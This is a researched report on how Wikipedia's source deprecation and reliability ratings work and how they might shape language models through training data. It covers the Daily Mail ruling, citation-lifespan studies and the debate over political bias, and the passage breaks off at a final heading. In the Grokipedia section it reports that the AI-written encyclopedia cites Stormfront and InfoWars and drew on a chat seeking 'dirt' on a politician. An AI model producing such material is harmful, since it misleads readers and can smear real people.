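# How Source Bans and Reliability Ratings on Reference Sites Reach Language Models

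## How encyclopedias and forums decide which sources may be cited

Source deprecation is a ruling by Wikipedia's volunteer editors that contributors should generally stop citing a particular publication. Editors of the English-language Wikipedia made the first such ruling on 8 February 2017, against the British tabloid the Daily Mail, and their list of deprecated sources now has more than sixty entries. Other community sites, such as Reddit and Stack Exchange, have their own rules about links and references. These rules were all written for human contributors, but AI companies train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on text from the same sites. Developers have also used the sites to help choose which other web pages to train on. A decision about citations could therefore affect which claims a model presents as true and which newspapers it presents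 as reliable.

### The Daily Mail decision

The case began in January 2017, when an editor writing as Hillbillyholiday asked whether Wikipedia should prohibit the Daily Mail as a source. *Wikipedia ban condemned by Daily Mail* (Mayhew, 2017) quotes the proposal for "something just short of blacklisting", which would let editors cite the paper only after showing a need to use it instead of other sources. Mayhew counted 84 participating editors, 58 of them in favour. The newspaper counted 75 votes, compared them with Wikipedia's 30 million registered accounts, and called the result a politically motivated attempt to stifle the free press.

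The Wikipedian's *What's the Truth, What's the Use?*, a blog post from that week, reprints the first paragraph of the summary that closed the discussion. The closers found the Mail "generally unreliable" and its use as a reference "generally prohibited", especially where more reliable sources exist. Mail stories would no longer help show that a subject was notable enough for an article, and a software filter would warn anyone who tried to cite the paper. Supporters had pointed to the paper's reputation for poor fact-checking, sensationalism and outright fabrication.

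The closers also answered the main objections, which BetaNews' *Wikipedia bans use of Daily Mail as a source* reproduces. Some editors had said the Mail was reliable on certain subjects, and the closers replied that, if so, better sources should exist for those subjects too. They accepted that the paper may have been more reliable in the past, and that an editor might need to cite it in an article about the paper itself. They left the continued use of other poor sources to other discussions.

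The first of those replies assumes that anything true in a disreputable newspaper will also appear in a reputable one, and Wikipedia's guidance now adds the inference that a claim found only in a deprecated source may well be false. This is surely right for football scores but less certain for exclusives. The Wikipedian describes the National Enquirer's report that John Edwards, then a US presidential candidate, had fathered a child in an affair. The report was true, but Wikipedia editors argued over whether to mention it until other outlets confirmed it.

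Much of the press called Wikipedia's 2017 decision on the Daily Mail a ban. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that supports Wikipedia, replied that it was "not a blanket ban" and that volunteers, not the foundation, generally set editorial policy, in a statement reprinted in *The Daily Mail does not run Wikipedia* (TeeVeeed, Milowent and Forsyth, 2017). An editor on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard later pointed out that the editors who closed the discussion hadn't used the word "deprecate" either, but thought their wording was a near-perfect definition of it. The label came afterwards, and later proposals borrowed the language of the 2017 summary. An archived copy of Wikipedia's deprecated sources page from October 2021 lists what followed the decision: a warning filter in 2017, automatic reversal of some edits in 2018, and a second discussion in 2019 that upheld it.

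### The five statuses

Wikipedia editors record the results of discussions about sources' reliability in a public table called the perennial sources list. It covers sources that come up repeatedly and gives each a status.

| Status | What editors have concluded | What follows for a citation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | The source has a reputation for accuracy and for correcting errors in its areas of expertise | Editors may normally cite it, but still judge how much weight to give it | Associated Press |
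| No consensus, or marginally reliable | Editors disagree, or think the source reliable only in some circumstances | Editors judge each use separately | China Daily |
| Generally unreliable | The source is questionable in most cases, for instance because it checks facts poorly or publishes its users' contributions | Editors should normally avoid it, and never use it for information about a living person | CounterPunch |
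| Deprecated | A formal discussion has reached a consensus to deprecate the source | A general prohibition applies; the software may warn editors, who can dismiss the warning | The Sun (UK) |
| Blacklisted | Someone has persistently abused links to the site, usually by spamming | The software refuses to save an edit that adds a link, unless an administrator has exempted it | Breitbart News |

Wikipedia mostly blacklists sites for reasons other than unreliability, so blacklisting is not simply the lowest rating in the table. Change.org is on the blacklist because of concerns that people would use Wikipedia to canvass for petitions. The Heritage Foundation, an American conservative think tank, is there because editors saw evidence that it planned to expose the identities of Wikipedia contributors. Some sites have a second status in addition to being blacklisted. Breitbart is also deprecated,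 and Change.org is also rated generally unreliable.

The middle status also doesn't show why a source received it. According to the list's page on *Further classification*, the status groups sources that editors should approach with the same caution. A source can receive it because editors were evenly divided or because they agreed that the source is good for one purpose and bad for another. A source may be missing from the list because it is so good that nobody has questioned it or so bad that nobody has tried to use it.

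### From a dispute to an enforced rule

A case usually starts on the reliable sources noticeboard, a public page where editors ask whether a source can support a claim. If the dispute keeps returning, an editor can open a request for comment, a formal discussion that invites the wider community to take part. Wikipedia's deprecated sources page currently advises editors to propose deprecation only for sources that contributors often cite or discuss, because deprecation is mainly meant to save editors from repeating the same argument. Satire sites such as The Onion are rarely deprecated, since hardly anyone seriously argues that they are reliable. The list of deprecated sources therefore covers bad sources that people kept wanting to use and omits many worse ones that never came up.

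Discussions on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard can pose a yes-or-no question about a source. In February 2019, an editor asked whether to deprecate the National Enquirer and add a filter to warn people against using it. Often, though, participants choose among four options: generally reliable, additional considerations, generally unreliable, or deprecate. A 2024 discussion about websites owned by the marketing company Red Ventures used this format. Editors request blacklisting on a separate page.

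When the discussion ends, one or more editors write a closing summary. They are supposed to consider how well the arguments fit Wikipedia's policies as well as how many editors support each side. Their summary stands until a newer request for comment overturns it, unless it is clearly out of date. The closers can accept only part of a proposal. In the Enquirer case, they found a weak consensus for deprecation but none for the filter.

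Editors sometimes reverse their rulings. The October 2021 copy of the deprecated sources page includes CounterPunch, a left-wing American magazine that editors had deprecated that same month. After another request for comment in 2022, they returned it to "generally unreliable". In 2019, editors deprecated the Ukrainian broadcaster 112 Ukraine along with a batch of outlets associated with Russian disinformation. They noticed in 2020 that nobody had discussed it, and undid its blacklisting. These reversals complicate the study of language models, because a model trained on text from one month may have been exposed to a different ruling than a model trained on text from the next.

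Any editor may then add the source to the perennial sources list. An entry needs either one uninterrupted request for comment or at least two significant earlier discussions. A discussion with as few as two participants can count as significant if the source's name is in the heading, so a status may rest on a hundred people's arguments or on a handful of comments. The list flags most entries as stale after four calendar years without a new discussion, but editors should generally assume that the old status still holds.

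Enforcement depends on who is editing. An automated account called XLinkBot reverses links to most deprecated sites when unregistered users, or accounts less than seven days old, add them. Editors with older accounts see a warning they can dismiss. If the site is on the spam blacklist, nobody can save the link without an exemption. Existing citations need human attention, and editors can mark them with a tag that puts the article in a hidden maintenance category, according to Capipedia's *Template:Deprecated inline/doc*, a copy of Wikipedia's instructions. According to the deprecated sources page, editors should review old citations one at a time and not remove them indiscriminately, so a ruling can take effect slowly and unevenly.

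### What editors may still cite

Editors may still cite a deprecated publication for uncontroversial facts about itself, such as who edits it, and an article about the publication may link to its website. They may also cite it for its own opinions, if they attribute them. The entries for Breitbart and Occupy Democrats, a left-wing American site, both allow this but rule out citing the sites for facts. Editors may also use old Daily Mail articles in a historical context, because some editors think the paper was once reliable, but they may not use the paper's website as a record of what it once printed.

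In one of the stricter cases, editors deprecated Project Veritas, an American group known for undercover videos, in 2023. They pointed to its founder's history of deliberate fabrication and called for removing citations to his work in any medium.

### Ratings that depend on topic and date

Wikipedia's perennial sources list, as it stood in June 2025, gives the technology site CNET three ratings for different periods. It rates CNET's technology coverage from before October 2020 as generally reliable. It records no consensus for the next two years, because Red Ventures bought the site that October and executives pressed staff to write more favourably about advertisers. It rates CNET as generally unreliable from November 2022, when the site began using an AI tool that wrote more than 70 personal finance articles, over half of which later needed corrections. Thubron reports in *CNET's AI-generated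 news experiment leads to Wikipedia downgrading its reliability rating* that CNET said it had run the experiment "quietly" and not "in secret". The Wikipedia entry adds that Ziff Davis bought CNET in August 2024 and that the reasons for distrusting the site may no longer apply.

With the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, the split is by topic. Before 2024 the list rated it generally reliable overall, with a note that some editors thought it biased on Israel and Palestine. A request for comment that year produced three separate entries, which Wikipedia's perennial sources list still carried in June 2025:

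- On most subjects, including American hate groups and extremism, the organisation is generally reliable.
- On antisemitism where Israel and Zionism are not involved, editors can roughly treat it as reliable but must judge case by case, and the formal status is "no consensus".
- On the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, including antisemitism connected with it, the organisation is generally unreliable. Editors concluded that it acts as a pro-Israeli advocacy group and has repeatedly published false or misleading statements without retracting them.

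The League condemned the decision, and critics of the list more broadly accuse its editors of political bias.

People can follow such distinctions easily, but programs can easily miss them. Software that handles web pages in bulk often sorts them by domain, the part of an address that identifies the site, and CNET's articles from its reliable and unreliable years share the same domain. A domain can also change owners. According to the Daily Mail entry, dailymail.com once belonged to the Charleston Daily Mail, an unrelated American newspaper, and Wikipedia still has references that point there. A program that dropped every page at that address would wrongly penalise the Charleston paper.

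### Rules on medicine, Reddit and Stack Exchange

Wikipedia sets a higher bar for medical claims. Its medical sourcing guideline recommends reviews of the research literature, textbooks and guidance from major health bodies, and discourages relying on single studies or the popular press. A source that is respected elsewhere can fail this standard, as the popular health website Healthline did. In 2023, editors on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard debated whether to deprecate or blacklist Healthline, and did both. They said that non-experts wrote and reviewed much of its content and that its errors were sometimes dangerous.

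Reddit has no equivalent of the perennial sources list. Volunteer moderators write the rules for each subreddit, or topic forum, and can set a tool called AutoModerator to remove links to chosen domains. The r/politics forum adopted a list of approved domains in 2017, and r/science has long asked for recent peer-reviewed research. Other forums keep lists of banned sites, sometimes for reasons other than reliability. In January 2025, many subreddits banned links to the social network X in protest at its owner, Elon Musk. A site may therefore be absent from Reddit because of a boycott rather than poor quality.

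Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, is mostly concerned with attribution. Under its referencing rules, contributors who copy other people's work should link to the original, name the author and quote only the relevant part. The rules do not rank publications. Contributors to its Skeptics site are also expected to support their claims with references, which readers judge by voting and commenting. Wikipedia is unusual in having central, written verdicts on so many named outlets, which is why most of the evidence about language models concerns Wikipedia.

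### How a ruling could reach a language model

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining. Developers assemble a corpus, a very large body of text drawn mostly from the web, and have the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of text, adjusting its internal numbers each time to slightly improve the prediction. The model can more easily produce facts that recur in the corpus. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a much smaller set of examples and ratings so that it answers questions helpfully and behaves as they want. Fine-tuning can change how a model describes a newspaper, regardless of what it learned in pretraining.

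In this report, a model believes a claim if it consistently treats the claim as true, across differently worded questions and in tasks that depend on it. One answer to one question is weak evidence of belief. A model has a source preference if it favours the same piece of information when a prompt attributes it to, say, the Guardian rather than the Daily Mail. A belief or source preference counts as an inherited judgment only if a site's sourcing decision helped to cause it.

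That last condition is hard to meet. Wikipedia's own account is that deprecation merely writes down the status a source already had under the site's general rules, and the Mail had lost several libel cases before 2017. A model could learn to distrust the paper from reports of those cases without any help from Wikipedia's editors. *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, an essay on the website of the researcher Renée DiResta, asserts that whoever controls what Wikipedia considers reliable controls what machines, and then people, learn. It may be partly right. But no published study appears to have followed a single deprecation decision all the way into a model, and the claim bundles together several routes that need separate evidence:

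1. The encyclopedia's text is itself training material. If editors remove a claim because only a deprecated source supports it, or rewrite it to match a better source, a model that trains on the article reads the revised version.
2. Developers can use links from Wikipedia or Reddit to decide which web pages to collect. An outlet that contributors may not link to would then supply fewer pages to the corpus.
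3. Developers often run a quality filter, a program that scores collected pages and drops the low scorers before training. If they build the filter from encyclopedia articles, or from pages that those articles cite, it may favour writing that resembles the approved sources, even on sites that no editor has ever discussed.
4. Some text discusses an outlet's reputation directly. Wikipedia's article on the Daily Mail, the news coverage of the 2017 decision and the many copies of the perennial sources list on other websites could all teach a model that the paper has a bad name, without changing its view of any particular story.
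5. With live search, a chatbot fetches web pages at the moment someone asks a question. A ruling can then affect the answer with no training at all, through what the Wikipedia article contains that day and which sources it cites.

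## What deprecation changes in the encyclopedia's own citations

A ruling against a newspaper doesn't change any article by itself. Somebody has to remove the old citations and discourage new ones. Otherwise, language models will train on the same Wikipedia articles as before. Editors on the English Wikipedia do seem to act on their rulings when it comes to citations, but it is much less clear what happens to the claims those citations supported.

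### Citations before and after a ruling

Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, tracked the English edition's references from 2010 to 2020. They collected about 3.2 million revisions, or saved versions, of 20,000 randomly chosen articles, and 23.8 million revisions of the 10,000 most-read articles. They left out edits by bots. Three of the seven authors worked at the Wikimedia Foundation.

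Each revision received two scores, reference need and reference risk. Reference need is the share of sentences needing a citation that don't have one. A machine-learning classifier identifies the sentences that need one. A sentence giving the number of homes a hurricane destroyed would qualify. If an article has 40 sentences that need citations and 30 of them have one, its reference need is 1 − 30/40, or 25%. Reference risk is roughly the share of an article's citations that point to a deprecated or blacklisted source. In September 2021 this meant 36 deprecated domains and 18 blacklisted ones. The score doesn't count sources that editors rate "generally unreliable", which is a less severe rating.

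Reference need fell by about 20 percentage points over the decade. Reference risk was below 1% throughout, so there was little to clean up. In the random sample, risk began to fall in 2018, the year editors created the perennial sources list. But in the most-read articles it began to fall in 2016, before either the list or the Daily Mail decision, so some of the improvement must have other causes.

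More direct evidence comes from how long citations last. Baigutanova and colleagues compiled a history of 4.2 million citations to sources on the list, recording when each was added, when it was removed, if ever, and when editors deprecated or blacklisted the source. The median lifespan of a citation fell by over two-thirds from the year before a source's classification to the year after. The values marked on their graph fit a drop from 146 days to 45. The 75th percentile fell by about two months.

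The researchers excluded the Daily Mail and The Sun from the main analysis behind this result because editors had repeatedly reconsidered the two papers' status. In an appendix that includes them, their citations tended to last a long time. The Daily Mail, the best-known deprecated source, is therefore an exception to the finding that people are most likely to quote about deprecation.

The before-and-after design has no comparison group of similar sources that editors discussed but left alone. A long argument about a newspaper draws attention to it, so editors might have removed its citations faster whatever the outcome. The people adding the citations may also change. Once the software starts warning editors about a source, experienced contributors may stop citing it, and a larger share of new citations will come from newcomers, whose edits others often check quickly. The median would then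 fall even if nobody became more diligent about removing citations. That would still be an effect of the ruling, but Baigutanova and colleagues infer a different one, that the label encouraged editors to remove bad references.

The researchers' definition of lifespan also excludes citations that nobody has removed, because they have no end date. The median therefore measures how quickly editors removed the citations they did remove, but not what share of the old ones survived.

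Another of their comparisons partly makes up for this. The share of articles citing at least one of the 54 risky domains fell from 0.95% before 2018 to 0.17% by March 2022. The researchers made the same calculation for 791 false, misleading or satirical news sites that Melissa Zimdars, a media scholar, had listed in 2016, and found that 0.65% of articles cited them at both dates. If Wikipedia's editors had become stricter about bad sources in general, that share should have fallen too. The comparison is imperfect, because editors mostly rule on sources that contributors keep citing, and heavily cited sources have further to fall. Still, it is hard to attribute a fivefold drop to a general trend when the share citing the other list didn't change. Rulings very probably do reduce citations, but "two-thirds" is not a reliable estimate of how much.

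The remaining risky citations are more common in articles about culture and the media than in articles about biology and other sciences. Biographies, which make up around 30% of Wikipedia, have some of the highest scores. If rulings affect models through Wikipedia's text, the effects should show up more in what models say about celebrities than in what they say about biology.

Baigutanova and colleagues also studied how new editors learn the rules. They matched novices who had edited an article on the same day as an experienced editor with novices who hadn't, and compared their later edits. On the randomly chosen articles, an edit by a novice without this exposure raised reference risk by 0.4 percentage points on average, while an edit by a novice with it left the score roughly unchanged. On the most-read articles, both averages rounded to zero. Editors may well learn from one another to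 avoid deprecated sources, but the measured effect is small.

### The same source in other languages

Each language edition of Wikipedia makes its own rules, and most have never drawn up a list of sources. *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues, 2023) found such lists in twelve editions in May 2023. Editors were actively maintaining six of them: English, Russian, French, Persian, Swedish and Chinese. The English list covered 1,156 domains, the Chinese 211, the Russian 60 and the Persian 14, while the French list didn't give its sources explicit ratings. Only 15% of the domains on the Russian list were also on the English one.

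A source that is off limits in the English edition may therefore be treated as ordinary in other editions. The Russian online newspaper lenta.ru was on the English edition's blacklist, yet it was the main reason the Russian and Armenian editions cited blacklisted and deprecated sources unusually often. The Daily Mail appeared in 181 language editions, more than any other source in those two categories.

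Some of these citations probably came from the English edition. For each source, the researchers compared the set of articles that cite it in English with the set that cite it in another language. They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of articles in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was greater for deprecated and blacklisted sources than for reliable ones, and translation is one likely explanation. In the Uzbek edition, 73% of the articles that cited a deprecated or blacklisted source had begun as translations, as had 58% in the Hebrew edition. The figure was under 5% in large editions such as the German and Japanese.

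A translator who copies an article usually copies its references too. If an editor later removes one from the English article, it stays in the translation until somebody notices. Baigutanova and colleagues had only a snapshot of each article, so they couldn't observe this, but it would explain the overlap. The training data for a multilingual model can therefore include both the cleaned-up English article and a translation that still cites the deprecated source.

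### An encyclopedia with different rules

Grokipedia allows another kind of comparison because the rulings of Wikipedia's editors don't bind it. Elon Musk launched this encyclopedia, which the Grok AI model writes, on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded 883,858 of its articles within days of the launch, almost the whole site, and compared them with the Wikipedia articles of the same titles. Triedman declares a part-time contract with Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's paid data service, and states that the research was independent of it. The researchers have published their data and code.

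| Measure (October 2025) | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Share of citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Share of citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, leaving out Grokipedia articles marked as adapted from Wikipedia | 0.9% | 11.7% |

Fifty-six percent of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia, and these were very close to the originals. Grokipedia's sourcing differed most from Wikipedia's where Grok had changed the text more. On controversial topics, 21.7% of Grokipedia's articles cited a blacklisted source.

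Some of the difference doesn't reflect worse sourcing. Grokipedia's articles are much longer and cite about twice as many sources, so each has more chances to include a bad one. As a share of all citations, blacklisted sources were a little under four times as common on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, not nine times. The shortfall in "generally reliable" citations is also partly due to Wikipedia's editors mostly rating sources they argue about, which tend to be news sites. Grokipedia's hundred most-cited domains included fewer mainstream news outlets than Wikipedia's, but 19 academic sources to Wikipedia's two. An encyclopedia that cited a journal instead of a newspaper could score worse on this measure with no loss of quality.

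None of that explains Grokipedia's 42 citations to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and 34 to the conspiracy site InfoWars. Wikipedia cited neither. Triedman and Mantzarlis also found 1,050 links to Grok chatbot conversations that users had shared on X. Grokipedia's article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt drew on a conversation in which the user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him.

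Grokipedia has a different author from Wikipedia, no volunteers arguing over each edit, and an owner who regards Wikipedia as propaganda. Any of these differences could account for its citations, so the comparison can't show what Wikipedia would cite without deprecation. It does show that a text derived from Wikipedia can keep much of its wording but little of its sourcing policy. Even among the Wikipedia articles in the comparison, 21.8% cited at least one "generally unreliable" source.

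### Removing almost 700,000 links

In 2026, Wikipedia's editors began removing links to archive.today, a far larger job than removing citations to any newspaper had been. The site stores copies of web pages, and editors link to them so that readers can still check a source after the original page has vanished. In January, archive.today began using its visitors' browsers to flood a small blog with traffic. The site's operator had fallen out with the blogger, who had written about who might be running it.

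*English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) describes a request for comment that opened on 7 February and eventually drew more than 200 editors. The main objection to deprecation was that many pages survived only on archive.today. On 18 February, evidence emerged that the operator had rewritten some stored pages to insert the blogger's name. Editors could not rely on an archive that altered its copies to check citations, and two days later the discussion closed with a consensus to deprecate the site, remove the links and eventually blacklist it.

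The English Wikipedia had more than 695,000 of these links, on around 400,000 pages, according to heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links*. Editors were supposed to go through them by hand. They could delete the archive link if the original page was still online, and otherwise they were supposed to look for a copy at another archive. Volunteers wrote guidance, listed the busiest affected articles and made a script that highlights the links on the page.

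The French Wikipedia soon blacklisted archive.today as well, but an administrator refused a request to block it on every Wikimedia project, because there were "too many usages on too many wikis" for one edition's decision to settle the matter. Gyrovague's *archive.yesterday*, a post by the blogger whom the site had attacked, reports that the global block came on 15 June. By then archive.today had begun sending Wikipedia's readers to the Tehran Times. According to Gyrovague, Wikipedia also changed its citation templates, the standard forms that editors fill in to create a reference, to stop displaying existing links to the site, which editors had been dealing with one page at a time.

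The number of links that editors remove, even one as large as 695,000, is a poor guide to how much of the encyclopedia's content they change. As a reader pointed out beneath Mitchsavl's article, an archive link is not itself the source. If an editor deletes it, the article still makes the same claim and cites the same newspaper. Readers lose a way of checking the claim, which matters if the original page has gone, but a model trained on the article's prose would not be affected.

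### What happens to the claim

With a deprecated newspaper the editor has a harder choice, because the citation may be the only support a sentence has. Suppose that an article says an actor grew up in Leeds and cites an interview in the Daily Mail. An editor who wants the citation gone can do any of the following:

- Delete the citation and leave the sentence, perhaps with a tag asking for a better source.
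- Find another outlet that reports the same thing and cite that.
- Delete the sentence, or rewrite it so that it no longer mentions Leeds.

When editors remove a citation to a deprecated source, they may leave the sentence unsourced, cite another outlet or delete the sentence. These edits look identical in a record of citation lifespans, but they could have different effects on a language model. Suppose the sentence says that an actor grew up in Leeds. If it stays, the model can still learn the claim from the article, with or without a source. A new citation changes only which outlet appears beside the claim, and that matters only if the developer keeps the references in the training text. The model's evidence about the actor changes only if the sentence is deleted. Even then, the claim may survive in the original interview, in translations of the article and in old copies of Wikipedia.

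Baigutanova and colleagues did not measure which of these happens. Their data show when a citation was added and removed, but they note that they cannot tell whether a source supported the sentence it was attached to. Their reference need score cannot settle the question either. It would rise if editors removed citations and left the claims in place, and it fell. But risky sources accounted for less than 1% of citations, so even if editors had left every one of those claims unsourced, the average would barely have changed. Triedman and Mantzarlis compared passages of text as well as citations, but they compared two encyclopedias, not the same sentence before and after a ruling.

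The question looks answerable, since Wikipedia keeps every past version of its articles. For each removal of a deprecated source, a researcher could find the sentence it supported and check whether the sentence was still there a month and a year later, and with what citation. The researcher would need to do the same for citations to sources that editors had never ruled against, because contributors rewrite sentences all the time and this ordinary turnover would otherwise look like an effect of deprecation.

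For now, we have only the assumption behind the Daily Mail decision, that better sources will carry whatever is true in the paper. If that is correct, editors will mostly find new sources for accurate claims and remove false ones, and a model trained on the article will lose little except errors. Otherwise, some true claims will disappear too. The balance probably also depends on the subject. Wikipedia is strictest about living people, so editors may be quicker to delete a badly sourced sentence from a biography than from an article about a film.

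## Whether the reliability ratings are accurate or politically slanted

We can safely assume that better sources will carry whatever is true in a deprecated newspaper only if editors have deprecated the right newspapers. A language model that picks up accurate ratings should become more accurate, because it will give less weight to outlets that often get things wrong, but one that picks up slanted ratings will pass the slant on to people who have never looked at Wikipedia. Slant also does more damage than random error. Random misjudgments partly cancel out over many questions, but if editors are consistently too hard on one side of politics, a model that learns from them may lean the same way across many subjects.

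### The critics' case

The most quoted figures come from the Media Research Center, a conservative American group that monitors the press. In February 2025 it looked up Wikipedia's status for outlets that the company AllSides had rated for political leaning. AllSides' *Wikipedia*, a page that collects accusations of bias against the encyclopedia, gives the results. Of 29 right-leaning outlets, Wikipedia listed 22 as generally unreliable, deprecated or blacklisted, five as having no consensus, and none as generally reliable. It listed 84% of left-leaning outlets as generally reliable.

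The Center's campaign site, MRC Free Speech America (2025), concludes from this that Wikipedia has "effectively blacklisted" 100% of right-leaning media. That is an exaggeration, since 22 out of 29 is 76%, and editors can still cite a "no consensus" source such as the Washington Examiner when they judge it suitable. However, the gap between 0% and 84% is large.

The size of the gap depends on which outlets count as right-leaning. *How Wikipedia Launders Regime Propaganda* (Rindsberg, 2024) found two American conservative outlets with the top rating, the Wall Street Journal and the defunct Weekly Standard. More importantly, AllSides' ratings measure political leaning, not accuracy, so the gap the Center found could come from editors' prejudice or from more mistakes by the right-leaning outlets in its sample.

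Rindsberg's comparisons of similar outlets are more telling. Editors rate the New York Post, a right-leaning tabloid, generally unreliable and its left-leaning rival, the New York Daily News, generally reliable. Two Chinese state outlets, China Daily and Xinhua, have the middle status, a better rating than most of the conservative American press has. The Daily Wire, a conservative site also rated generally unreliable, offers weaker evidence when it counts 445 Wikipedia citations to itself and over 1.6 million to the New York Times. The Times has been publishing since 1851 and covers far more subjects, so it would have far more citations under any policy.

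Critics also object that very few people make these decisions. The Daily Mail decision passed with the support of 58 editors. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and is now a fierce critic of it, calls its notion of consensus an "institutional fiction" in Encyclosphere's *Nine Theses*. *Templates and sovereignty*, a study of five language editions, offers some scholarly support, arguing that relatively small groups of users wrote many of Wikipedia's most important rules while claiming to speak for the community.

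For language models, the most important objection is that rating a whole outlet unreliable also excludes its true reports. In *Abolish source blacklists*, Sanger lists stories that disfavoured outlets broke and mainstream ones accepted only later. One is the New York Post's 2020 report on a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the son of the future president. Other newspapers eventually authenticated some of the emails on it. Sanger also cites the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, but this example is less convincing because people still dispute the theory. Sanger would abolish the list and let editors cite almost any outlet if they attribute controversial claims and acknowledge how different groups regard the source.

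### What defenders reply

Wikipedia archives its discussions of sources, so anyone can check why an outlet lost its standing. The Wikipedian's *The Right's War on Wikipedia* (2025) reviews the record of the outlets that the Media Research Center defends. Breitbart had come up on the reliable sources noticeboard at least 16 times, and had run a fabricated claim linking the politician Chuck Hagel to a nonexistent group called "Friends of Hamas". The Daily Caller had promoted a fake nude photograph of the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Newsmax had settled a lawsuit over false claims about the 2020 election. The Media Research Center isn't a neutral party, because editors had deprecated it too, in 2020.

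The Wikipedian concedes that the charge of favouring left-leaning sources "isn't entirely baseless", but attributes the pattern to conservative outlets doing less reporting and more commentary. *Wikipedia Co-Founder Jimmy Wales Defends Blacklist Previously Exposed by MRC* (Olohan, 2025) reports that Wales also defended the choice of sources as quality control in October 2025.

Editors have ruled against many left-wing and state-run outlets too. They have deprecated Occupy Democrats, The Grayzone and MintPress News, and they rate the Daily Kos generally unreliable. They have also deprecated the Russian broadcaster RT and the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, though Rindsberg is right that other Chinese state media have received better ratings.

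Under Wikipedia's rules, editors are supposed to judge bias separately from accuracy, and their ratings of Fox News suggest that they sometimes do. In 2010 they concluded that Fox was politically biased but generally reliable, and they kept that rating for ten years. In 2020 they withdrew it for politics and science, citing Fox's downplaying of the pandemic, allegations that it had spread misinformation about climate change, and its false reports of "no-go zones" for non-Muslims in British cities. By June 2024 they rated Fox generally unreliable on those two subjects but not on others. Editors knew about Fox's politics in 2010, so dislike of those politics can't be the whole explanation for the change, though a critic could answer that the editors in 2010 were not the same people who later downgraded it.

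A list of an outlet's blunders doesn't show its error rate, and every large news organisation makes blunders, which weakens the defence of the ratings. A noticeboard discussion usually begins with a complaint about one outlet, and participants then look for that outlet's mistakes. Nobody appears to have published a fair test, in which people would check random samples of claims from outlets across the political range without knowing the source, then compare the error rates with Wikipedia's statuses.

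### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, governments took up what had been mostly an argument among commentators. CJR's *The Right Takes Aim at Wikipedia* (2025) reports that in January Elon Musk complained that Wikipedia treats "legacy media propaganda" as a valid source. In April, Ed Martin, a federal prosecutor in Washington, wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation alleging that it let foreign actors spread propaganda and was violating its obligations as a charity. In August, two Republicans on the House Oversight Committee asked the foundation about organised attempts to manipulate articles, and in October Senator Ted Cruz asked it about political bias, including in the ratings of sources.

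This attention is partly due to language models. In *The Right-Wing Attack on Wikipedia*, DiResta (2025) argues that conservatives want to displace Wikipedia because AI developers rely on it so heavily for training. Wikipedia has since added Grokipedia, Musk's alternative encyclopedia, to its list of deprecated sources.

The pressure doesn't seem to have changed the ratings. In autumn 2026, CNN and MS NOW (formerly MSNBC) were still rated generally reliable, the Daily Wire and The Federalist were still rated generally unreliable, and Newsmax and the Daily Caller were still deprecated.

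### How far other raters agree

If Wikipedia's editors were badly biased, their ratings should differ from those of people who judge outlets by other methods. The best evidence on how such people rate outlets comes from *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023). The paper compared six sets of expert ratings, not including Wikipedia's, that used different criteria and covered 11,520 web domains in total.

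Correlations between pairs of rating sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The researchers then estimated the missing ratings and combined every set except one proprietary set into a single score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). This score captured about 68% of the variation in the ratings.

Some of these scores can be set beside Wikipedia's statuses:

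| Outlet | Combined expert score (2022 ratings) | Wikipedia status (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 0.86 | Generally reliable |
| The Guardian | 0.75 | Generally reliable |
| MSNBC (now MS NOW) | 0.59 | Generally reliable |
| Fox News | 0.53 | Generally unreliable on politics and science |
| Daily Caller | 0.47 | Deprecated |
| Daily Kos | 0.41 | Generally unreliable |
| Breitbart | 0.30 | Deprecated and blacklisted |
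| Newsmax | 0.29 | Deprecated |
| Infowars | 0.05 | Deprecated and blacklisted |

These nine outlets are only an illustration, but the two orderings are similar. The awkward cases are in the middle, where MSNBC and Fox News score 0.06 apart but Wikipedia rates MSNBC generally reliable and Fox News generally unreliable on politics. The right-leaning Daily Caller also scores slightly higher than the left-leaning Daily Kos but has the harsher status. Critics of Wikipedia could make a stronger case from these examples than from the Media Research Center's percentages. However, the comparison isn't quite fair to Wikipedia's editors, because some of the ratings behind the combined score deduct points for political bias, which Wikipedia's rules treat separately from reliability.

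One of the six sets of ratings comes from Ad Fontes Media, an American company that has at least three analysts rate each article, with left, right and centre views equally represented. On Lin and colleagues' common scale, its ratings put the New York Times at 0.81, Fox News at 0.61 and Breitbart at 0.51. The left-wing sites Common Dreams and Raw Story also scored poorly, at 0.60 and 0.53. A politically balanced panel therefore also rated the Times well above Fox and Breitbart, but it rated neither left-wing site above Fox.

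Raters can agree on the order of outlets and still disagree about where to set the cut-off that a ban requires. Many researchers treat a score below 0.60 from the ratings company NewsGuard as a sign of low quality. If every rater used 0.60 as the cut-off, Fox News would pass with Ad Fontes and narrowly fail with NewsGuard, which gave it 0.57. Common Dreams got 0.75 from the website Media Bias/Fact Check but 0.03 from a panel of eight professional fact-checkers.

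### Why agreement is not proof

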